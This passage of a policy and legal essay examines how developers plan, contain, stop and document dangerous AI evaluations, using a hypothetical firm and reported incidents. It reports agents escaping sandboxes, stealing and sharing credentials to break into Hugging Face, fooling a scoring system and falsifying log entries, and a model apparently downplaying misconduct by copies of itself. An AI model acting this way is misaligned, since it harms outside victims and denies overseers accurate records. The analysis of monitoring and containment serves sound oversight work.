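The plan should state what the monitors cover, whether they work during the test or afterward, and who responds to an alert. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterward. Such a review can help a developer improve its next test, but by then the agent may have been in someone else's database for weeks.

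Finally, the plan needs named approvers. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. Staff may be reluctant to sign, which is partly intended, because a person who must sign has a reason to read the plan first. A court can also examine what a named approver knew.

Existing standards for reporting evaluations mostly cover details that help readers judge whether they can trust a score. OpenAI advises evaluators to state the tools and budget that a model had and the known limitations of the test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a network of ten governments' AI institutes and counterparts, tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, and why, before they start. A developer could supply all of these details without recording whether the sandbox was closed.

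### Attacks on the sandbox itself

Before a dangerous test, the red team should attack the containment as well as the model's safeguards. The record should state who tried to escape the containment, how long they spent, what access and tools they had, what they broke, and whether the same attack failed after the repair.

Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test attack the sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet connection and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends doing this at length before the first evaluation run, since an evaluation may involve thousands of runs.

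This is better than using only human attackers, because the model may find flaws that they would miss. But it is somewhat circular, because staff must run the dangerous model in the sandbox before they know how strong the sandbox is. The second sandbox reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend attacks by both people and AI systems, but only recommend using AI where an agent that exceeded its instructions could not harm critical systems.

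The value of a record of failed attacks depends on the attackers' skill and effort. If Halden's red team was one engineer working for an afternoon, its failure to get out shows very little. A retest should include new attacks as well as the old one. Repeating the old attack shows that staff closed one route, but OpenAI's agents found a different one within about a day of the restart.

A red-team record that contains failures is often more credible than one with none. Anthropic searched its recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its standard sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It also found several configuration mistakes that models had used. None of these compromised outside systems, and Anthropic was still fixing them at the end of August. An auditor could ask when staff fixed each mistake and for the result of the next attack on it.

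### Who can stop the test, and when can it restart?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve companies' policies, and for halting deployment in nine. Most of these conditions concern what a model can do. Meta, for example, promises in its policy to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that the company can't reduce. That condition might not stop a hacking test in which an agent has just taken over an internal server, because the model's ability may be what staff expected. A dangerous test therefore needs a stopping condition based on what happens during the test.

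The existing conditions are also often loosely worded. According to Stelling and colleagues, most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions like pausing development. A developer can't break a rule worded that way, so following it is poor evidence of good faith.

Practice has improved since July 2026. OpenAI has a 30-minute rule for serious alerts and is working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answers an alert. In its report, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause a test, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests this was not clear enough before. Anthropic has gone further toward automatic stopping. When its monitor detects an escape attempt or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

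The rule should state which events end a single run and which end all of them. If Halden runs 500 agents at once and one finds a way out, the other 499 may do the same within minutes. The rule should also give the person on call authority to stop every run without first consulting the head of testing, who may be reluctant to delay the results.

AISI's response in July is a reasonable example to follow. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that, after detecting the unusual transfers, AISI ended the tests it was running and quarantined the affected environments, then cut off all users' access to the models involved later that day. Staff can do this quickly only if the controls work, so the Australian guidance advises organizations to test their emergency shutdown procedures in advance.

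Restart conditions are most convincing when the developer sets them while the test is still stopped. In August, AISI named three changes it would make before resuming its riskiest evaluations: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs evaluations and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that it had made these changes and could resume most of its work. AISI judged its own progress, though with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the conditions were broad enough that people could dispute whether it had met them. But readers could at least compare what AISI promised with what it reported doing. OpenAI's July restart took two days, and the company has not published any conditions it set beforehand.

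### How many breaches are too many?

Some events should stop a test at once. If one of Halden's agents contacts an outsider's system, that single contact is enough to show that the sandbox has failed. On July 8, OpenAI's agents reached a public bug-tracking page, which harmed no one. A rule to stop at any such contact, with a monitor able to detect it, would have ended the test about three days before agents broke into Hugging Face.

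It is harder to decide when to stop a test for minor breaches. Suppose Halden plans 2,000 runs and defines a minor breach as an agent using an internal service that its instructions forbid, without reaching anything outside the company. In its risk assessment, Halden decides that it can tolerate one such breach in 2,000 runs. Stopping at the first breach would often end a test that was going as expected, so Halden decides to stop at the fourth.

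If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, Halden should expect one breach on average, and there is about a 2% chance that a fourth breach will stop the test unnecessarily. If the true rate is 1 in 200, Halden should expect ten breaches, and the rule will stop the test 99% of the time, on average after about 800 runs.

Halden can check the number of breaches after every run without the statistical correction that a clinical trial's monitoring committee needs for repeated checks, because the number never goes down and the 2% already covers all 2,000 runs.

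The rule is much less good at catching rates in between:

| True rate of minor breaches | Stop at the second | Stop at the third | Stop at the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 (tolerated) | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 32% | 14% |
| 1 in 500 | 91% | 76% | 57% |
| 1 in 200 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |

If the true breach rate is four times what Halden said it would tolerate, the test still has a 43% chance of running to the end. Stopping at the third breach instead of the fourth would reduce that to 24% but cause more false alarms. Neither choice is obviously right, but a developer that writes down the table before the test has shown that it understood the trade-off. Choosing a limit of four after the third breach has already happened would not be evidence of good faith.

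The figures are also correct only if the monitor detects every breach. If it misses half of them, the chance of stopping a test with a true breach rate of 1 in 200 falls from 99% to 74%.

### Why a clean pilot proves so little

Halden might argue that it doesn't need such a strict rule because it has already completed 600 pilot runs without a breach. If each run has a probability p of a breach, the chance of no breaches in n runs is:

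(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.5%, the chance of a clean pilot of 600 runs is about 5%. That is unlikely but quite possible, and by the usual statistical convention Halden can't rule out a rate of 0.5%. At that rate, Halden would expect about ten breaches in the 2,000 runs of the full test, and about 100 if it later scaled up to 20,000 runs. To rule out anything worse than its tolerated rate of 1 in 2,000, Halden would need about 6,000 clean runs.

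All these sums treat the runs as independent, meaning that what happens in one does not affect the chance of a breach in another. OpenAI's runs were not. On July 10, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, where agents in later evaluations could use them. Agents in separate runs also repeated a technique that another agent had used to extract Hugging Face's files.

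Suppose Halden's 600 pilot runs took place in six groups of 100, and each group shared a package service that would spread one agent's discovery to the rest. Halden would then have closer to six observations than 600. Six groups without a breach are compatible with a 39% chance of a breach in any given group. In the full test, the number of breaches could jump from zero to 100 before anyone could react to the fourth.

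A shared mistake in the setup can have the same effect even if agents never communicate. Anthropic found unauthorized access in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500, but four of the six were attempts at the same challenge, whose fictional target had the name of a real website. AISI ran a single challenge 122 times with a live internet connection and reported that agents acted against real people or organizations in ten of those runs, or about 1 in 12. An average over many environments is therefore a poor estimate of the risk in one with a flawed setup.

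Developers can make the calculations more trustworthy by isolating runs from one another. The American agencies recommend single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents. Halden's stopping rule should also require the whole test to stop after any unauthorized message between runs. Such a message may be harmless in itself, but it would make the 2% and 99% figures invalid.

### Recording departures from the plan

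Suppose that on the second day of Halden's test, the monitor fails for 40 minutes and the engineer on duty lets the agents continue. The deviation record should give the time, what the plan required, what happened instead, why, and who approved it. NAAIMES similarly recommends that evaluators who adjust a test as they go document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. For a dangerous test, the record should also describe the effect on containment, which matters more than the effect on the score.

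The record should also include decisions to do nothing. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on June 27 that the run need not stop, the test continued as planned. A record limited to deviations from the plan might have omitted that decision, even though it may matter more than any other in the case. Similarly, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but in some cases human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. Requiring reviewers to explain each dismissal in a sentence would also help, because it would take them longer than clicking "dismiss".

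In an emergency, staff should stop the test first and write the note afterward. Otherwise, someone other than the person who wants to change the test plan should approve the change before it takes effect. An empty deviation record after a long test is a little suspicious, since even respectable clinical trials usually change their methods.

### Research that nobody can fully plan

Much AI research is exploratory, and developers can fairly object that they test a model because they do not know what it will do. A researcher who sees an agent try something strange may want to follow it up that afternoon. A plan that forbids this would make the research worse, and might make it less safe if the strange behavior turns out to be dangerous.

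The plan can allow for this if it fixes the limits of the test and leaves the questions open. Halden's researchers could reword a task freely, but they would need an approved amendment, with a new date and version number, before giving the agent another tool, a longer time limit, a network connection or a more capable model. Staff would keep every earlier version of the plan. The same approach could cover the training runs in which several of OpenAI's problems began.

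Approvers who receive five amendments to the plan each day will probably stop reading them. After a month, the plan may describe whatever the researchers wanted to do. An auditor could check how many amendments the approvers rejected, but a low number might also mean that the researchers proposed sensible changes.

Developers also can't write a precise trigger for behavior that nobody has imagined. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Few people would have thought of a rule against leaving messages in folder names. A broad trigger, such as any communication between runs, would cover that case, but a monitor would still have to recognize a folder name as a message.

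### Plans too dangerous to publish

A good test plan lists the safeguards that are off, the services an agent can reach and the places where nobody is watching, so publishing it could help criminals attack the developer's systems. A future model might even learn about its own sandbox from a copy online. Publishing general practices is less risky, as Anthropic's decision to publish its advice to partners suggests, but they don't show what happened in a particular test.

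Confidential deposit would avoid most of this danger. Before the test, Halden would send its risk assessment, test plan and stopping rule to an outside body, which would record when they arrived and keep them sealed. Halden would send any amendments the same way. After a serious incident, a regulator or court could open the file and compare it with the logs. The outside body would also publish a list of deposits, giving the developer, the date and the broad type of test, to keep Halden from adopting several plans at once, as the executives did with their trading plans.

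It is less clear who should hold the files. The U.S. government's center for testing AI models has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and has staff who report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Developers might worry that officials would use their secrets for political purposes, or the public that officials would do developers political favors. AISI has more technical experience, but it runs dangerous tests itself and would hold the plans of companies whose cooperation it needs. A private auditor would depend on its clients' fees. Hackers would also have a strong incentive to steal the plans, whoever held them.

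Secrecy can also go too far, because outsiders can't judge whether a developer met a standard they can't read. On August 3, the White House announced that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A deposit scheme would therefore need public rules about what a plan must contain and when someone may open it.

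Even then, a deposit proves only that the plan existed on a certain date, not that it was a good plan. If it was a bad one, nobody will object in time unless somebody reads it before the test. The hospital scheduling firm would also have to find out whose agent had broken in before it could ask a court to open that developer's file.

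## After an accident, which conduct and which records can be believed?

Often only the developer can tell a victim whose agent broke in. A developer's conduct in the days after an accident is easy to date and fairly easy to check, but most of it shows how honest people were once they knew of the harm. Negligence and recklessness depend on what they knew and did beforehand, so their later conduct isn't enough to judge the whole company.

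### Owning up, paying and hiding

Suppose Halden discovers at 3 a.m. that its agent is inside the hospital scheduling firm's system. By 4 a.m., staff have phoned the firm, listed everything the agent touched and copied every log. Halden later pays for the two lost days. These steps limit the harm and are to Halden's credit. But Halden could have responded the same way even if it had left its agent unattended over a holiday, or if its head of testing had ignored the engineer's warning, because people who knowingly take a risk may still be horrified when it goes wrong.

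The phone call is better evidence of honesty if Halden could easily have stayed silent. Halden risks little by calling if the firm has already traced the agent to Halden's servers, but if the firm thinks a faulty disk took its system down, the call could lead to a lawsuit that might never have come. Copying the logs at once may be the most convincing step, because staff who haven't read them yet can't keep only the ones that make Halden look good.

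Payment is the weakest evidence of whether a company acted in good faith, because a careful company may pay out of decency and a reckless one may pay to avoid a trial. Under Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, neither side can use a settlement offer to prove or disprove a disputed claim. Neither the scheduling firm nor Halden could therefore use Halden's offer to show whether Halden was at fault.

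Hiding an accident is usually stronger evidence of bad faith than reporting one is of good faith. In November 2016, hackers told Uber that they had copied its data on about 57 million riders and drivers. Ten days earlier, its security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about Uber's data security. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its program for rewarding researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. New managers disclosed the breach a year later. In 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge later sentenced him to three years' probation.

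Sullivan's conviction shows how much worse a false record can make things. It does not settle whether Uber's security was careless before the hackers got in, because the jury did not have to decide that. On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreements had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, and the Ninth Circuit rejected this in 2025. The same argument would probably fail for a developer that got a victim's permission after its agent had broken in.

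Courts often let a jury treat concealment as a sign that someone knew they had done wrong. But an engineer may hide an honest mistake for fear of losing his job.

### What a prompt report can earn

American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing anything and sends the pilot a dated receipt. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it can record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their license as long as the violation was inadvertent and the pilot filed the report within ten days. This waiver of penalties does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence, and pilots with another violation on record in the previous five years cannot use it.

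A similar program for AI testing would suit the engineer who saw an agent reach the internet in rehearsal, because the incident was a near miss that other developers could learn from. It would not protect the head of testing, who started the test knowing about the weakness. It also would not stop the scheduling firm from suing, because the aviation program limits only the regulator's penalties.

The receipt shows when the pilot filed the report, which is often before the pilot knows whether anyone else noticed what happened. But a prompt report doesn't show that the pilot was careful, or even especially candid, because a pilot can file purely as insurance.

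The SEC uses a looser approach for companies, known as the Seaboard criteria. In October 2001, it explained why it had taken no action against a company whose subsidiary's controller had falsified accounts. Within about a week of learning of the problem, the company had its auditors review it, and its board hired an outside law firm. The company soon dismissed the controller and two people who had supervised her poorly, and announced that it would correct its accounts. It also gave the SEC its interview notes without claiming legal privilege.

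The criteria broadly cover whether the company policed itself before the misconduct came to light, reported it, repaired the damage and cooperated with the authorities. Only self-policing gives much evidence of how careful the company was earlier. The SEC also considers whether the misconduct began as an honest mistake, negligence, recklessness or something deliberate, so it still examines fault when a company behaves well afterward. It did not promise leniency, and it warned that some conduct is too harmful for cooperation to excuse.

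By these criteria, OpenAI did fairly well on reporting and repair, since it published quickly, preserved the package service's storage and brought in outsiders. Its cooperation is in dispute, because California says the company answered subpoenas largely with public material.

### Why later repairs don't prove negligence

After the escape, Halden assigns a second person to watch its tests at night. The scheduling firm wants to tell the jury that Halden thereby admitted one person was too few. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids this argument. When a later precaution would have made an accident less likely, a party cannot use it to prove negligence or other culpable conduct.

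The drafters gave two reasons. A repair is weak evidence of fault, because even a careful company will learn from an accident that nobody could have foreseen. Companies might also put off repairs if each one could lose them a lawsuit. California's Evidence Code has a similar rule, which matters because the state's case against OpenAI is in a California court.

The rule has exceptions. If Halden testifies that it could not possibly have monitored the test at night, the firm can show that Halden was doing so a week later. Several federal appeals courts have also held that the rule covers repairs but not the investigation that led to them. On that reading, OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts could not be used to prove negligence, but its findings about what went wrong in July could. Its estimate that an improved monitor would have raised the alarm a day before the breach is harder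 to classify, because it concerns both the failure and the repair.

The rule does not stop an auditor from considering repairs, and a judge deciding whether to order changes at OpenAI will want to know about them.

### A breach that OpenAI may not have had to report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that state law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same way, although only California's law was in force in July. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The only one left covers models that deceive their developer to get around controls, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met every part of it. They think the hardest requirement to meet is that the incident show materially increased catastrophic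 risk, because the financial loss was limited and nobody was hurt.

The question of deception has become harder since they wrote. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents made great efforts to fool the automated system that scored their work, but only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A lawyer could argue that fooling a company's scoring system is deceiving the company. Another could reply just as reasonably that the scorer was part of the test and not one of OpenAI's safety controls.

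Arnold and Llerena object that a report is meant to start an investigation, but a developer may need to investigate before it can tell whether deception occurred. Even a mandatory report would contain little beyond the date and a short summary. To judge fault, a court would need to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long the developer took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it, and the report could leave out all of this.

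They recommend requiring developers to report the most serious events, such as loss of control or theft of a model, even when nobody is harmed. Agencies should be able to demand details, but where a full report would delay repairs, a developer could send a brief notice first and the full report later. Two reports would also be better evidence than one, because a court could compare the full report with what staff believed before they had worked out an explanation.

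The existing reports go to the state, not to the victim. California's general data breach law requires notice to people whose data has been stolen, but it puts that duty on the company that held the data. It would be odd if Hugging Face had a clearer duty to tell its users about the break-in than OpenAI had to tell Hugging Face.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, aims to improve how the government tracks AI safety and security incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, a House bill would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). With the weights, investigators could run the model again under similar conditions,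 which they cannot do with an employee.

### Backdated, missing and privileged records

After an accident, a careless developer has a reason to produce the careful documents it never wrote. Many American companies did something similar with stock options, choosing the official grant date afterward because options are worth more if dated to a day when the share price was low. Randall Heron and Erik Lie estimated in 2009 that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 23% of certain unscheduled grants made before late August 2002, but only 10% of those made later. The main change that month was a new requirement to report grants to the SEC within two business days. A short deadline for filing a document with an outsider leaves little time to backdate it.

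An investigator can sometimes catch a backdated test plan because it mentions a software version released after the date on the plan, or carries the approval of someone who was on a flight that day. But a careful forger can avoid such slips, and AI tools make it easier to produce a plausible set of backdated notes.

Selective retention is harder to detect, because every surviving document may be genuine. In 2023, a federal judge in San Francisco found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats for lawsuits over its app store. The company had let employees decide which chats to save, and the rest disappeared after 24 hours. One of these cases went to trial that November, and Google lost after the judge told jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt the company.

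Federal courts also distinguish between carelessness and intent when evidence is lost. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if a party failed to take reasonable steps to save electronic evidence for a lawsuit it should have expected, and the lost evidence cannot be replaced. If the loss puts the other side at a disadvantage, the judge can order whatever is needed to make up for it. The judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence before telling jurors to presume the evidence was unfavorable to that party, or deciding the whole case against it.

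If Halden's system deleted the monitoring log after 30 days because nobody remembered to turn off automatic deletion, the jury might hear only that the log was lost. If the head of testing read the log and then deleted it, Halden could lose the case. If Halden never kept a log, there is nothing to preserve and the rule does not apply. This is a serious weakness, because the developer with the worst records is the least exposed to sanctions over them. A law that requires specific records would partly solve the problem, since failing to keep them would itself be a violation.

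A developer may also have an excellent account of the accident and refuse to hand it over. American law generally protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and documents a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Companies therefore often have their lawyers hire the investigators.

Capital One tried this after a hacker took personal data on about 100 million Americans in 2019. The bank already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant. After the breach, the bank's lawyers signed a new agreement for much the same services, with Mandiant now reporting to them. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers who were suing. The court reasoned that Mandiant would have written a very similar report even if nobody had sued. Capital One had also weakened its case by first paying for the work as an ordinary business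 expense and by sharing the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

The same question could arise over any report that CrowdStrike wrote for OpenAI's lawyers. Withholding such a report is poor evidence of guilt, because careful companies also consult lawyers. But we should be wary of a developer that publishes the favorable conclusions of a privileged investigation and withholds the rest. A court may decide that the developer gave up the privilege by doing so. Privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it, so OpenAI could not hide its on-call notes from June 27 by attaching them to a letter to its lawyers.

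### What a cryptographic hash can prove

Cryptography can guard against backdating more reliably than legal penalties can. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but even the smallest change to the file produces a completely different one. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody can recover a file from its hash except by guessing.

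Halden could use a hash to show that it had not altered its test plan:

1. Before the test, Halden runs the finished plan through SHA-256 and gets a hash of 64 characters.
2. It sends the hash, but not the plan, to an outside body, which publishes the hash with the date.
3. After the accident, Halden gives the plan to the court.
4. The court's expert runs that file through SHA-256 and compares the result with the published hash.

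If the two match, Halden must have had this exact file by the published date. To cheat, it would have needed two different plans with the same hash, one careful and one careless. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, so a machine making 10²¹ attempts a second would need roughly ten billion years. Researchers sometimes find shortcuts, as in 2017, when a team produced two different documents with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. A cautious developer might therefore publish hashes from two unrelated functions.

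This method also avoids some of the difficulty over who should store dangerous plans, because the outside body never sees them. However, Halden could later claim to have lost the file, and a hash is useless without it. Depositing the whole plan confidentially prevents that, but gives hackers something to steal. A developer could reasonably deposit hashes for every test and sealed copies for only the most dangerous ones.

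A matching hash proves that Halden wrote the plan, but not that the plan is true or complete. The plan may say that two people will watch the agent when Halden had only one on duty, and staff could have left out the warning from the rehearsal. The hash also doesn't rule out other plans, so the outside body should list every hash it receives, as it would list sealed deposits.

Halden can protect a running log in a similar way by including in each entry the hash of the previous one. Changing or deleting an old entry would then alter every later hash. If Halden sends the latest hash to an outsider every ten minutes, it cannot rewrite anything older than ten minutes without creating a mismatch. But the chain cannot reveal events that were never logged or entries that were false when written.

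### Six days inside OpenAI

False entries are a practical problem in AI testing because the agent under investigation may be able to write in the record. METR found that agents had falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts it reviewed from the Hugging Face incident. A developer can therefore hand over its logs honestly and still mislead an investigator.

Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt carried out the investigation for METR and Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that they were to look only at events from July 7 to July 13. The formal period began on June 26, but almost everything they reviewed came from July 7 or later.

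The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, which is fair, but the answer was also likely to shift some of the blame onto the test's impossible tasks. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs.

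The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They had an AI model read most of them because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They also had a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files from the period.

They checked whether the transcripts were complete by comparing them with the message board, a separate record of the same events. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. With the roughly 285 transcripts they had by the second visit, they could identify the writers of only 3 of the 15 messages about attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that those transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, and the same test matched 99 of 100 messages to a likely writer.

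With one miss in 100, agents outside the set are unlikely to have written more than about 5% of the messages. Some transcripts still had gaps, so METR puts the overall coverage at a bit over 90%. The test can't detect an agent that never used the board. Still, it is a good method for any auditor, who could, for example, pick 100 alerts from Halden's monitoring system and look for each one in the on-call notes. Hugging Face's own records, which OpenAI could not influence, also show that the agents lost access on July 13, as the transcripts do.

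The analysis is harder to trust. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. In one case, it misleadingly downplayed an agent's malicious behavior. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had been too harsh. METR did not catch the model lying but says it might have missed this. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the model's output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that he and his colleagues manually checked the most important claims as best they could.

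Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the team discovered the efforts to manipulate records only on its second-to-last day. She had arrived believing that the agents wanted to steal answers, but most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring worked. The falsified entries the team found were small, obvious tests, but she cannot rule out subtler ones, or that agents did more after July 13. If OpenAI had ended the inquiry after the first two visits, the published account would have been wrong about important things, even if everyone involved had been honest.

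### Was it independent?

Some LessWrong commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* thought the investigation's terms made it nearly worthless. One said the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, since the agents' misconduct began before the period investigated and continued after it. The same commenter objected that the investigators had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the activity, and that using a model involved in the incident to analyze the incident would fail badly if models were really conspiring. Another argued that the report wasn't independent, because OpenAI could remove material from it and could decline to invite the investigators next time.

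Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its data proved inadequate, and that the result was much better than a report from OpenAI alone.

The investigators concede much of the criticism. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their conclusions, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI told them that it had encrypted the research model and withdrawn it from its own researchers too.

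The report seems fairly reliable about what the agents did, because it contains findings that embarrassed OpenAI and describes its own weaknesses in unusual detail. Its narrow scope is a more serious problem than the editing, at least for judging fault. A court would need to know the staff's state of mind, but the investigation covered the agents' reasoning and did not examine who approved the July 7 restart or what they had read. OpenAI's own report does not supply this information either. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a review on LessWrong, complains that it includes no reasoning by any employee. The investigation's report and OpenAI's, published on the same day and totaling 128 pages, do not show whether anyone at OpenAI was reckless.

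### Proposals for deeper investigations

METR had asked for something more ambitious in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would examine whether particular training had taught the model to misbehave, whether it would behave worse in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

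Such an inquiry would help a court decide what the developer could have foreseen. But the court would also need internal messages and approvals, which a company is unlikely to volunteer. One of the LessWrong critics wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and can compel people to produce evidence. Federal law keeps the board's final reports out of lawsuits for damages, although litigants can use its investigators' factual findings. The rule encourages people to be frank about causes and leaves blame to the courts.

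DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported in November that lawmakers had proposed a board to review AI and cybersecurity incidents. The board's usefulness would depend heavily on its powers. An earlier Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the government dismissed in January 2025, could not compel anyone to hand over documents.

Audits before an accident raise a similar question about depth. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much an auditor was able to check:

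| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, some internal documents and key staff | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including internal messages about safety | Possibly early 2027 |
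| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, using several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

The two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. Only the highest is meant to rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The higher levels cost much more, so they make the most sense where an error would be very harmful or the company has strong reasons to cut corners.

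The difference between the two lower levels is large for dangerous testing. An AAL-1 auditor who spent three weeks on one of OpenAI's public models in June 2026 could have done excellent work without hearing of the package service. An AAL-2 auditor would have been entitled to information on previous incidents and records of how staff handled warnings, and might well have found the message board.

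Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. A certificate for Halden's sandbox should expire when Halden adds an outside link or a much more capable model. If Halden produced the expired certificate in court, the scheduling firm could ask which level of audit it came from, which systems the auditor saw, and what Halden had changed since.

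## Does rewarding documentation make testing safer?

Records that help investigators can also hurt the company that kept them. If Halden's engineer writes a warning, the scheduling firm's lawyers will show it to the jury, and a developer that expects this may write less. Some scholars and lawmakers would therefore reward good records with protection from liability. Critics reply that companies will produce the records without taking care in their testing.

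### The same flood, before and after

Courts often describe reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. The jury should judge P as it looked beforehand, but they already know what happened.

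In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether people can ignore that knowledge. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour slide show, with recorded testimony, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could keep an operator there through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris began to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Some students acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors in a case where the city had decided not to hire one and a barge had lodged under the bridge, flooding a bakery.

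Only 6 of the 25 committee members (24%) would have hired the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. About half the jurors had heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. The warning made almost no difference. Of the jurors who heard it, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of the rest.

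The jurors were probably the ones who got it wrong. According to the testimony, the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. If a flood required high water, its probability was below 10% even before considering the chance of a jam. Still, Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may also underestimate dangers that haven't happened yet, a bias that would affect developers when they approve their own tests.

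The experiment was small, and its jurors were students who decided alone. Nobody told them that the bakery had the burden of proof, which may have widened the gap.

Both groups had read a city memo recommending that Duluth consider a winter operator. Three quarters of the students who decided before the flood still chose not to have one. A memo like that would look decisive after an agent escaped from a sandbox, although many reasonable people might have disagreed with it the day before. The engineer's warning at Halden was much stronger because it reported that an agent had already got out.

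### When the analysis itself angers the jury

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked 489 adults eligible for jury service to judge car accident cases. In some versions, the carmaker had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the harm it would prevent and decided it was not worthwhile. Overall, companies that had analyzed the risk faced punitive damages (money awarded to punish, on top of compensation) more often, and even a sound analysis did not make these awards less likely.

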